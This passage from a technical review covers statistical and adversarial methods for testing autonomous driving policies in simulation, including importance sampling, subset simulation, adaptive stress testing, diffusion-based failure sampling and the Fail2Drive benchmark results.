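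The mean does better here only because the policy that crashes less also scores better in ordinary runs. A scores better than B in ordinary runs, and more runs won't change that. If the developer expects a shift that makes B the better choice, the CVaR at 5% is more useful. With 1,000 runs, it ranks B ahead about 97% of the time because the two tails are so different.

### Limits that hold for any distribution of costs

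An error bar computed from the sample can't account for a severe failure that the sample missed. Vincent and colleagues use upper limits that hold for any distribution of costs, as long as the runs are independent and come from the same simulator. The analyst chooses an error rate $\delta$, the highest acceptable chance that the limit is wrong. The examples below use 5%.

The limit on the failure probability is the highest $q$ at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of at least $\delta$. With no failures, this gives the $3/n$ rule. With ten failures in 1,000 runs, the limit is 1.7%. The limit on VaR is one of the observed costs. With 1,000 runs and α at 5%, it is the 39th highest cost, a little further into the tail than the 50th to allow for a lucky sample.

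The limits on the mean and CVaR start from the largest likely error in the observed distribution. With probability $1-\delta$, the share of runs at or below any given cost is too high by at most

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The analyst then treats $\varepsilon$ like the gap $d$ between simulator and road, setting the cost of the lowest-cost share $\varepsilon$ of runs to the maximum possible cost $M$ before computing the mean or CVaR. If $M$ is 100 and crashes and scrapes occur in exactly their expected shares, the results are as follows.

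| Measure | Estimate | Limit from 1,000 runs | Limit from 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, policy A | 1.99 | 5.82 | 2.37 |
| Mean, policy B | 2.40 | 6.19 | 2.78 |
| CVaR at 5%, policy A | 20.8 | 97.4 | 28.5 |
| CVaR at 5%, policy B | 10 | 79.7 | 17.0 |

With 1,000 runs, $\varepsilon$ is 3.9%, so hypothetical runs at the maximum cost $M$ fill most of the 5% tail, and the CVaR limits are close to $M$. A CVaR limit can't fall below $M$ until $\varepsilon$ is smaller than α, which takes 600 runs at the 5% level and about 15,000 at the 1% level. A VaR limit needs only 59 runs at the 5% level and 299 at the 1% level, and it doesn't require a maximum cost. Vincent and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated walking and swimming robots. With 100 runs per limit, the limits on VaR and failure probability were tight, while the limits on the mean and CVaR were somewhat loose.

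Choosing the best of several policies weakens the guarantee. Vincent and colleagues imagine 100 identical policies, each with its own runs and its own limit. The developer picks the policy with the lowest limit, but the limit is low only because that policy had the luckiest runs. With $m$ policies, the chosen limit is sure to hold only with probability $(1-\delta)^m$, which is 36% for 20 policies at a 5% error rate. The remedy is to compute each limit with a stricter error rate:

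$$\bar\delta = 1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}$$

For 20 policies this is 0.26%, and the limit after zero failures doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$. Vincent and colleagues tested the correction by choosing among 20 plans for a simulated robot hand turning over an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They allowed the limit to be wrong 20% of the time. The chosen plan's limit was wrong more often than that without the correction, but not with it. If all policies drive the same scenarios, their results are not independent, and the analyst should use $\delta/m$, which is slightly stricter. The correction keeps the chosen policy's limit valid, but doesn't show that this policy is the best of the 20.

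Vincent and colleagues also account for the gap $d$ by adding it to $\varepsilon$ when bounding the mean and CVaR. With a gap of 1% and 1,000 runs, A's CVaR limit rises to 100, which rules nothing out. For the failure probability, the analyst adds $d$ directly to the limit. If $d$ is 0.1%, a million clean runs give a limit of 0.1003%, and a billion more would barely lower it. The analyst has to find $d$ by other means, such as combining simulated runs with real ones.

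### Importance sampling

With plain sampling, nearly all runs are uneventful drives. In importance sampling, an analyst makes dangerous situations more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a lorry cuts in front of the car in one run out of 1,000 under the base distribution, and the policy crashes in 1% of those runs and in no others. Its failure probability is then one in 100,000.

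The analyst first chooses a "proposal", a new distribution $q$ from which to draw the runs. Here, a lorry cuts in during half of them. Each run $x$ then gets a weight, which is the likelihood ratio $w(x) = P(x)/q(x)$. Runs with a cut-in have a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and the rest have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or 1.998. The estimate is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of runs:

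$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}$$

In 20,000 runs there will be about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.002 / 20,000, or one in 100,000 runs. The relative error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need ten million runs, 500 times as many, to achieve the same relative error. The analyst can also estimate CVaR by replacing the plain average in its formula with an average that uses the same weights.

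The ideal proposal would draw only failing runs, in the same relative proportions as under the base distribution. Every weight would then equal the failure probability $p$, so a single run would give the exact answer. But as O'Kelly and colleagues note, building this proposal requires already knowing $p$. In practice, the analyst has to find a proposal close to the ideal one.

### The cross-entropy method

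The cross-entropy method builds a proposal distribution in rounds. In each round, the analyst samples runs from the current proposal, selects the worst ones, such as the worst 10%, and fits the next proposal to them, using weights to correct for sampling from the current proposal. The severity threshold for selection rises each round until it reaches the level that counts as failure. The analyst then draws a final sample from the last proposal and computes the weighted estimate of the failure probability.

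For example, suppose that a car ahead brakes with a severity that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the policy crashes if the severity exceeds 4. The crash probability is about 3.2 in 100,000. Suppose also that the proposal is a normal distribution and only its mean can move. With large samples, the worst 10% of runs in the first round would have a severity above 1.28. Their average, 1.75, becomes the new mean. In the second round, the threshold is 3.04 and the mean moves to 3.32. In the third round, more than 10% of runs exceed 4, so the threshold is set to 4 and the mean moves to 4.23.

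With this last proposal, 59% of runs end in a crash, and about 450 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%. Three learning rounds of 1,000 runs each bring the total to about 3,450, compared with 3.2 million for plain sampling. This case is unusually easy because it has only one uncertain quantity and one way to crash.

### Multilevel splitting and subset simulation

Another way to reach a rare event is through a series of less rare ones. This is the idea of multilevel splitting, and engineers use a version of it called subset simulation. In the braking example, one run in ten has a severity above 1.28, one in ten of those is above 2.33, one in ten of those is above 3.09, and one in ten of those is above 3.72. Of the runs above 3.72, 31.7% are also above 4. Multiplying the shares gives

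$$0.1^4 \times 0.317 = 3.17\times10^{-5}$$

The analyst doesn't know these thresholds beforehand, but can find them from the runs. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) shows how to do this for power grids. With 1,000 runs per level, the analyst sets the threshold so that the worst 10% exceed it, and those 100 runs become "seeds" for the next level. The computer makes a small random change to a seed and accepts or rejects it by a rule that keeps the runs in proportion to the base distribution. It also rejects any change that takes the run back below the current threshold. Each seed produces a chain of nine further runs, so the next level again has 1,000.

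The braking example would take 4,600 runs in all. If the runs at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 20%, and plain sampling would need about 800,000 runs to match it. The actual error is larger because runs in the same chain are correlated. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains that a very small share makes every level a rare-event problem of its own, while a large one requires many levels. The method also needs a graded measure of danger, such as time to collision, because a record of crashes alone has no intermediate levels.

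### The 2018 highway study

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a complete driving system with simulated cameras and laser sensors. They used their six-car motorway scenario to test one policy that relied mainly on laser readings and another that also used camera images. The proposal could change the cars' positions, directions and speeds, as well as 404 weights in the neural network that drove the other vehicles, for a total of roughly 500 uncertain quantities.

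The learned proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. Under these proposals, other cars boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster. The simulator could also run up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor, so O'Kelly and colleagues estimated the total speedup over road testing at 10 to 300 times the number of processors.

The gain in precision was smaller. For the laser policy at the strictest threshold, 100,000 plain runs gave an estimate of 20 dangerous runs per million with a standard error of 14. The same number of runs from the learned proposal gave the same estimate with a standard error of 9. At the loosest threshold there was no gain. These comparisons leave out the learning rounds, which took 500,000 runs for this policy. With all 600,000 runs, plain sampling would have had a standard error of about 4.5 at the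 strictest threshold, half that of the learned proposal.

The method looks better on the camera policy, whose learning rounds took only 20,000 runs. At the strictest threshold, the learned proposal cut the standard error from 46 to 18 per million with 50,000 runs each. But its estimates were lower than those from plain sampling at all four thresholds, including one where it gave 190 per million against 432. This could be chance, since the thresholds share the same runs, but it would also be expected if the proposal seldom reached some kinds of dangerous run.

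### Missed failures and exploding weights

The lorry example shows how this can happen. Suppose the policy also crashes in ordinary traffic, without any cut-in, about once in 100,000 runs. Its true failure probability is then two in 100,000. The 20,000 test runs include 10,000 without a cut-in, and there is a 90% chance that none of these ends in a crash. In that case the analyst reports one in 100,000, half the true figure, with a stated error of about 10%, and cannot detect the mistake from the data. In the other 10% of cases, there is usually one such crash. Its weight of 1.998 is about a thousand times that of a cut-in crash, so the estimate jumps to 11 in 100,000, more than five times the true figure. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the test, but a developer normally runs it once.

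An automatic search for a proposal can make this worse. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) explain that methods with a single proposal can converge on one kind of failure and miss others. They use several proposals at once and reuse the runs from every round. In *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) trace some of the instability to proposals with thin tails, which hardly ever produce runs far from their centre. They mix in a distribution with heavier tails and reduce its share as the search proceeds. Both papers test their methods on general engineering problems.

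Weights also become more extreme as the number of uncertain quantities grows, because the ratios for independent quantities multiply, just as they do over the steps of a drive. Suppose there are 500 independent, normally distributed quantities, and the proposal shifts each mean by a tenth of a standard deviation. Then 100,000 weighted runs estimate an ordinary average only about as precisely as 670 unweighted runs. If each mean shifts by a fifth of a standard deviation, the estimate is less precise than one from a single unweighted run. O'Kelly and colleagues had to restrict their proposals tightly to keep the weights stable, and they left methods better suited to many dimensions for future work.

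In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) cap the weights by drawing a fixed share of runs from the base distribution. If that share is $s$, no weight can exceed $1/s$. They also derive an upper limit on the failure probability that, unlike the usual limits, is valid for weighted runs. In a braking example with two cars, their limit approached the true failure rate of 0.8% much faster than the limit from plain sampling. The gain was small for a simulated drone with 12 state variables. After a million runs, their limit was 1.38% and the limit from plain sampling was 1.43%, for a true rate of about 1.37%.

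Those failures are fairly common, and for rarer ones the cap on the weights can account for most of the limit. The lorry proposal already draws half its runs from the base distribution, so its weights never exceed 2. With 20,000 runs and 100 cut-in crashes, Dietrich and colleagues' formula gives a 95% limit of about 87 in 100,000, while a plain test of 20,000 runs without a failure would give 15 in 100,000. Importance sampling makes the estimate much more precise if the analyst has found every important kind of failure, but a guarantee that doesn't assume this can be weaker than the one from plain sampling.

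### Current use in driving tests

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to whole trips through simulated city traffic. At each moment, the software picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. All other vehicles behave as usual, so each contributes a factor of 1 to the importance weight. The software has no access to the tested system's internals, so it estimates danger from how a human driver would cope in the same position. This works less well if a learned policy fails where a human wouldn't.

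The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports results for Autoware, an open-source ADS. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also revealed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed. At this crash rate, plain simulation would have worked too, since about 33,000 simulated miles would contain 100 crashes. A system as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles for the same number. Reducing the simulated mileage matters most for such a system, but checking the weighted estimate against plain sampling would also take the most simulation.

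Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, presented 17 research papers to 21 practitioners at a large car company. One of the papers used subset simulation to estimate how often a driving system fails in realistic traffic. The practitioners said that their own testing already included similar techniques, but that scenario spaces with many dimensions were a key limitation. Even simple scenarios need many parameters, and the practitioners could not tell which ones the published studies varied or how the methods dealt with the rest. They also had no agreed way to measure how much of the scenario space a test had covered, or to decide how much was enough. Although this is one company's experience, the difficulty with many dimensions is consistent with the arithmetic of weights.

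### A precise answer about the wrong traffic

The error bars in all these methods cover only sampling error, not mistakes in the base distribution. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that in sampling-based tests the user generally chooses the scenario parameters without drawing directly on crash records. If the base distribution assumes that lorries cut in once in 1,000 drives, but on real roads they cut in once in 200, a policy with an estimated crash rate of one in 100,000, with a 10% error, has a true rate of five in 100,000.

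Liu and colleagues compare their simulated traffic with crash records. The simulation has 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan. This is reassuring, though they had also tuned the simulated drivers' errors to reproduce the recorded mix of crash types. The comparison also covers people driving among other people, and O'Kelly and colleagues point out that such traffic data can't show how people behave around an automated car.

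Reweighting can correct the frequency of cut-ins without any new runs. At a frequency of one in 200, the weight of each cut-in run rises from 0.002 to 0.01, and the same 100 crashes give an estimated crash rate of five in 100,000. A weighted test can serve several cities with different traffic if its proposal covered the situations that matter in each city. But reweighting runs on dry roads can't show that the policy crashes in 3% of cut-ins on wet roads, just as it couldn't show the effect of worn brakes.

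## Searching for failures with an adversary

Importance sampling and splitting produce failures in order to measure how often they happen. An adversarial search uses every run to find failures and does not measure their frequency. A program called the adversary controls part of the simulated world, such as the other road users or the errors in the sensor readings, and learns from run to run how to make the tested policy crash. The crashes it finds can help engineers repair the policy, but they are much less useful for deciding which of two policies is safer.

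### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give a full account in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. At each time step $t$ the adversary picks a disturbance $x_t$, the simulator advances by one step, and the adversary receives a reward:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure}\\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

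Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, $p$ is the probability density that the engineers' model assigns to the disturbance, $R_E$ is a bonus, and $d$ is the miss distance, or how close the run came to failure. The miss distance guides the search until a run fails. Adding log densities is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so among failing runs, the one with the highest density receives the highest reward.

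Suppose the adversary can add an error to a distance reading at each of four steps. The errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the policy crashes if they add up to 8 metres or more. A single error of 8 metres lowers the reward by 32, but four errors of 2 metres lower it by only 8 in total, so the adversary learns to spread the error out. The search returns the best run it found as a sequence of disturbances that engineers can replay exactly.

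Without the likelihood term, an adversary could make almost any system fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. They worked on collision avoidance for aircraft, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to cars. Its adversary controlled how pedestrians accelerated at a crossing and how much the car misjudged their positions and speeds.

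### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Because AST concentrates on one likely failure, it can miss the others. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, try to sample all kinds of failure in the proportions in which they would occur:

$$p^{\star}(x \mid \text{failure}) \propto p(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}$$

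Their method, DiFS, uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. The software draws a first batch of disturbances from the base distribution, simulates each one, and records a safety margin, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. It trains the network on the least safe share of the batch, often half, with the margin as an extra input. The network then generates disturbances for smaller margins, the software tests them, and the cycle repeats with a lower margin threshold until the threshold reaches failure. The rounds resemble those of the cross-entropy method, but a diffusion model can represent failures in several separate regions much better than a normal distribution.

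In the distance example, suppose readings that are too short also cause a crash, because the car brakes so hard that the car behind hits it. If these crashes happen when the errors add up to less than −8 metres, a perfect sampler would draw half its crashes from each side, whereas AST would usually settle on one side.

Delecki and colleagues compared the methods on five problems, including a car at an intersection and a simulated lunar lander. The lander fails about once in 1.8 million runs, so they needed two billion plain runs to collect enough true failures for the comparison. DiFS produced a close match for 88% of the true failures and AST for 3%, although more of AST's runs ended in failure (91% against 67%). *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern for sensor noise in driving. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced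 too many failures of a rare kind and too few of the others.

Neither AST nor DiFS estimates the failure probability, and deriving one from their runs would require importance weights.

### A commercial truck and a vehicle cutting in

Until July 2026, most tests of these methods used simple driving models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) then applied both methods to the planner of a commercial automated truck. Three of its nine authors work for Torc Robotics, a trucking company that also supported the study.

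In the simulated scenario, a vehicle merges into the truck's lane on a highway. The adversary can change only where the truck perceives that vehicle to be. The noise model is a normal distribution with a standard deviation along the road of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. Warner and colleagues treat this model as a specification, not a measurement of a real sensor, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet it should be at least as safe as the simulated one. But the model draws a new error at every step, so its errors can cancel out. A misaligned sensor can be wrong in the same direction for several seconds, which could be more dangerous even if the errors are smaller.

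| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision | Average log density of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | none | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| AST | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 1,000 | 300 | about 3% | −1,491 |

AST found far more collisions than DiFS, but the collisions DiFS found were much more likely to occur, even though AST is the method designed to find the most likely failure. The result also depended heavily on AST's settings. In short tuning trials of 300 runs, with the same planner and scenario, the share of runs with a collision ranged from 3% to 100%.

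Warner and colleagues then analyzed 300 AST failures using principal component analysis, which describes a large set of sequences as combinations of a few basic patterns. The failures fell into three clusters. For each cluster, the researchers reconstructed a typical sequence of position errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". These sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried. Errors just before impact mattered most, and errors along the road mattered more than errors across it.

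The analysis also revealed a weakness in AST. The adversary first shifted the perceived vehicle to the right, although a collision required only a leftward error. The three clusters describe the failures that AST tends to produce, so the planner may have other weaknesses that the analysis could not show.

### What a found failure proves

The truck's collisions prove that the planner can crash in this simulator, but the 94.6% is only the adversary's success rate and doesn't measure how often the planner would crash. The only evidence on frequency comes from plain sampling, where zero collisions in 2,000 runs gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.15% on the collision rate for this scenario and noise model.

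The density of one failure doesn't measure how common failures are either. Lee and colleagues report one near-collision between aircraft with a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which they call an unnormalised measure of likelihood. In the distance example, a policy that crashes on both sides fails twice as often as one that crashes on one side, but the most likely failure has the same density for both policies.

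A search that finds no failures proves even less. Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18. For the other 82, they could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed one. Passing a hard test also doesn't guarantee passing easier ones. The eight open-source driving systems examined in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* mostly lacked this consistency.

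### Crashes that no driver could avoid

In two of the three crossing scenarios that Koren and colleagues studied, the pedestrian was at fault, and the designers could not learn from the crash what to change. In the third, the car was at fault because it ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road. Adversaries can also exploit unrealistic physics in a simulator. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which a vehicle spins in place or makes an impossible turn to hit the tested car.

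*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* uses the term "false rejection" for a test that fails a vehicle in a situation it could not have handled. A simple way to check for this is to calculate how hard the vehicle would have had to brake. At a closing speed of 13 metres per second, a truck that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to match the other vehicle's speed, even with no reaction time. Warner and colleagues applied this braking limit to the nine DiFS collisions and classified four as unavoidable and five as planner failures.

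Researchers can keep an adversary plausible in several ways, including AST's likelihood term and the penalties Corso and colleagues mention for simulated drivers who break traffic laws. Nie and colleagues argue that a penalty is too weak for impossible behaviour, since a path through a building is invalid however dangerous it is. Their generator, SAGE, is trained to rank any path that complies with the map above any path that doesn't, and only then to weigh danger against realism. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of blame.

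The accuracy of a likelihood term depends on the model behind it. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions caused by sudden, aggressive manoeuvres, which they judged to be even rarer than their model implied because it left out the early warnings that make pilots more careful. A traffic model can err in the other direction and assign almost no probability to reckless driving that does occur.

### Why adversarial scores are hard to compare

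An adversary that adapts to each policy tests each one under different conditions. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that combines real and simulated vehicles and makes the surrounding traffic more aggressive when the tested vehicle drives safely. In a demonstration, this adjustment raised the frequency of hazardous events from 2.64% to 5.80%. If a better policy faces harder traffic, two policies of very different quality can get similar scores.

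The choice of adversary can change both a policy's measured crash rate and how it ranks against other drivers. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduces a training method called ADV-0, compares eight scenario generators. The same learned policy crashed in 14% of runs with the mildest generator and 70% with the harshest. On ordinary recorded traffic, it crashed less often than a simple rule-based driver (16.8% against 19.0%). That ranking held under six of the eight generators and reversed under the other two.

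One remedy is to run every policy on the same fixed scenarios. *ScenePilot* (2026) replays its scenes with three controllers, and *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) averages over three so that a scene isn't hard merely because of one policy's flaws. But *ScenePilot*'s scenes caused collisions in 89% of runs on average, which makes it hard to tell a good policy from a mediocre one.

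Frozen scenarios can also be unfair if the search used one of the policies being compared. If the set consisted of the ten scenarios in which policy A crashed, A would have a mean cost of 100 and B would probably look far better. Scenes selected from B's scrapes would favour A. *Challenger* (2025) ran three other driving models on scenes selected because one model had failed in them. A substantial portion caused failures in the others too, so some weaknesses are shared, but the model used for selection is still at a disadvantage.

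Another remedy is to search against both systems with the same budget. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the adversary for making one aircraft system fail while the other succeeded, then swapped the roles. Each search returned 27,000 flight paths, including 28 near-collisions that only the new system allowed and 39 that only the old one allowed. Plain sampling also indicated that the new system was safer.

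The evidence is weaker than these totals suggest, because many of the paths began from the same encounter. The near-collisions came from 10 starting encounters for the new system and 22 for the old one. If the two systems were equally safe, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. A fixed budget is still necessary, since the search found more near-collisions the longer it ran. But a fixed budget doesn't make the searches equally effective, and the truck study shows how much the settings can matter.

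### Training on the test and holding generators back

Once developers retrain a policy on the failures they find, those failures lose much of their value as a test. Suppose an adversary finds 100 crashes of a kind that accounts for a tenth of the policy's failures in traffic. If retraining fixes only this kind, the policy's pass rate on the 100 scenarios rises from zero to 100%, while its failure rate in traffic falls by only a tenth. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) warns that retraining can improve performance on such a narrow set without correcting the underlying weakness. It adds that a generator may settle on a few easy attacks or exploit loopholes in the simulator.

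A partial answer is to test with generators that were not used in training, as the ADV-0 experiments do. ADV-0 alternates between training a driving policy and updating an adversary, which changes the path of a nearby vehicle in a recorded scene. The ideal adversary weights each path by its probability in ordinary traffic times $e^{-J/\tau}$, where $J$ is the policy's total reward and $\tau$ is an adjustable parameter. The worst case over a KL ball has the same exponential weighting. Because $J$ includes progress and comfort, the adversary also gives more weight to paths that make the policy stall or leave its route. In practice, the software estimates $J$ with a geometric approximation, whose rank correlation with the true reward is 0.77.

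The experiments compare five ways of training, each with six learning algorithms and five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a crash. CAT is an earlier adversarial method, and the heuristic generator follows simpler rules.

| Training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
| ADV-0 without generator updates | 16.7 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 23.9 |
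| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| Heuristic | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 |
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 |

Robustness to one generator carried over to the others. Compared with training on recorded traffic only, training with ADV-0 lowered the crash rate by 8.5 percentage points against its own adversary and by 7.6 to 9.7 points against three generators not used in its training. However, the generators are related, since all four alter traffic in recorded scenes, and SAGE and ADV-0 share their two corresponding authors. The results therefore don't show that the gains would extend to fog, worn brakes or a faulty sensor.

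In the same table, ranking the five training methods by their crash rates in recorded traffic gives the same order as ranking them with SAGE or the heuristic generator. With the ADV-0 and CAT generators, only the third and fourth places swap, by 0.2 points or less, which is far smaller than the variation between seeds. The rank correlation is 1 for the first two generators and 0.9 for the other two, so the adversarial tests added almost nothing to the ranking from ordinary tests in recorded traffic. But these policies crash in about a sixth or more of ordinary runs, which provides enough crashes to compare them. For policies that crash once in 100,000 runs, a test of ordinary size would usually contain no crashes, and the ADV-0 results can't show whether an adversary would rank such policies correctly.

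## How well average scores hold when conditions change

In the ADV-0 experiments, all the policies crashed often, and only the surrounding traffic changed. Several benchmarks published in 2026 test stronger policies under other changes, such as unfamiliar obstacles, darkness, or small errors that build up as the policy drives. In these tests, the ordinary average still separates weak policies from strong ones, but it often ranks the strong ones in the wrong order.

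### Paired routes in Fail2Drive

CARLA benchmarks usually test policies on the kinds of scenario they were trained on, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests for this with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a single alteration, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian, or a car parked at an odd angle. The difference in score within a pair therefore measures the effect of the alteration. The alterations fall into 17 classes. A rule-based planner with access to the true scene succeeded on 95% of the altered routes, so nearly all of them are drivable.

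Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned policies three times each. They report CARLA's driving score, the success rate (the share of routes finished in time without a traffic violation) and the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects, while the other six use sensors.

| Policy | Driving score on Bench2Drive | Harmonic mean, ordinary routes | Harmonic mean, altered routes | Success rate, ordinary | Success rate, altered |
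|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 59.9 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 39.1 | 31.4 |
| UniAD | 45.8 | 41.2 | 33.9 | 36.3 | 27.6 |
| Orion | 77.8 | 52.5 | 48.5 | 52.0 | 46.0 |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 72.4 | 61.5 | 70.7 | 56.7 |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 80.8 | 67.5 | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 80.9 | 62.2 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 86.4 | 64.8 | 85.0 | 58.0 |

In relative terms, the success rate fell by 22.8% on average (about 15 percentage points), while the driving score fell by only 8.6%. The driving score fell less because a route that includes a collision still earns partial credit.

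### Blocked roads and painted walls

In one class of altered routes, trucks, vans or hay bales completely block the road, and the correct response is to stop and wait. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5% on these routes, even though it receives the exact position of every object. TransFuser++, which has a laser sensor as well as cameras, did best of the four strongest policies, but its harmonic mean still fell by 26.7%. In one run it detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to continue at full speed.

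In another class, a wall stands across the road, usually with a full-size photograph of a road printed on it. The four strongest policies all fell from a score of about 100 to zero. SimLingo steered along the road in the photograph and identified a car in it. TransFuser++ also failed, although its laser sensor measures distance, which the photograph doesn't change.

Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned cues specific to CARLA instead of a general idea of free and occupied space. The construction-site results support this, as TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero without the main warning sign and PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero without the traffic cones. Neither the painted wall nor the mattress appeared in the ordinary runs, so the mean and CVaR of those runs could not have revealed that problem.

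The loss varied greatly with the kind of change. For the four strongest policies, the harmonic mean fell by 53.6% where the route called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road. It fell by 33.6% where they had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, and by 7.2% where they had to slow down for something that looked unusual. Harmless distractions beside the road had little effect. The overall drop of 22.8% therefore depends on how many routes of each kind the designers included, and it doesn't predict the loss in a particular city.

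### Does the ordinary average predict the new order?

Gerstenecker and colleagues don't report rank correlations between ordinary and altered routes, so the ones here are newly calculated from their table. On the harmonic mean, Spearman's coefficient is 0.89 across all seven policies. A random order would match this well only about once in 160 times, so the average on ordinary routes clearly helps predict performance on altered ones. But most of the agreement comes from the three weakest policies, which are far behind the rest in both conditions, and among the best four the coefficient is only 0.4.

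| Score | All seven policies | Best four |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.89 | 0.4 |
| Success rate | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Four policies provide little evidence, because a random order of four would give a coefficient of at least 0.4 in 9 of 24 cases and perfect agreement in 1 of 24. The coefficient is also sensitive to small score differences. SimLingo leads TransFuser++ by only 0.1 points on the ordinary routes, and reversing their order would make the coefficient 0.8. Success rates on the altered routes are uncertain too. With 100 routes and a rate near 60%, the standard error is up to 5 points, while the best four policies range only from 55.0% to 61.1%.

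Developers usually quote scores from Bench2Drive, an older CARLA benchmark of 220 short routes, but these scores predict even less about the leading policies. HiP-AD scores higher than SimLingo on Bench2Drive, and SimLingo scores higher than TransFuser++, but the order is reversed on Fail2Drive's altered routes. The order is also reversed on Fail2Drive's ordinary routes, so the alterations don't explain the reversal. An average from one set of routes may therefore fail to carry over to another, even when the scenarios are familiar.

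### Averages near the ceiling

The top four policies on the *Bench2Drive* leaderboard are within three points of each other. BridgeDrive scores 86.87 and HiP-AD scores 86.77. *AutoAgent0* (2026) lists driving scores of 81.9 for BridgeDrive and 67.1 for HiP-AD on Fail2Drive's altered routes. If both benchmarks' scores are for the same versions of the policies, the gap between the two grew from 0.1 points to almost 15.

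Fail2Drive's ordinary routes have a ceiling of their own. *AutoAgent0* is about a supervising system that checks a policy's plans and, if it rejects them, has a language model choose a recovery manoeuvre. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) adds a different runtime system to existing policies. Both papers test BridgeDrive with and without the addition:

| System | Driving score, ordinary routes | Success rate, ordinary | Success rate, altered |
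|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeDrive alone | 91.6 | 95.0 | 75.0 |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 91.7 | 95.3 | 85.3 |
| BridgeDrive with ROSE-Drive | 91.6 | 99.0 | 94.0 |

The ordinary driving score can't distinguish between the three systems. On the altered routes, one fails four times as often as another.

A nearly perfect average can hide a large safety difference even when conditions do not change. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) adds safeguards to a camera-based planner and tests it with and without them on 3,625 scenes. With the safeguards, the number of scenes in which the car caused a collision or left the road fell from 103 to 45. The mean score rose only from 0.936 to 0.957, because about 97% of the scenes had no such incident even without the safeguards.

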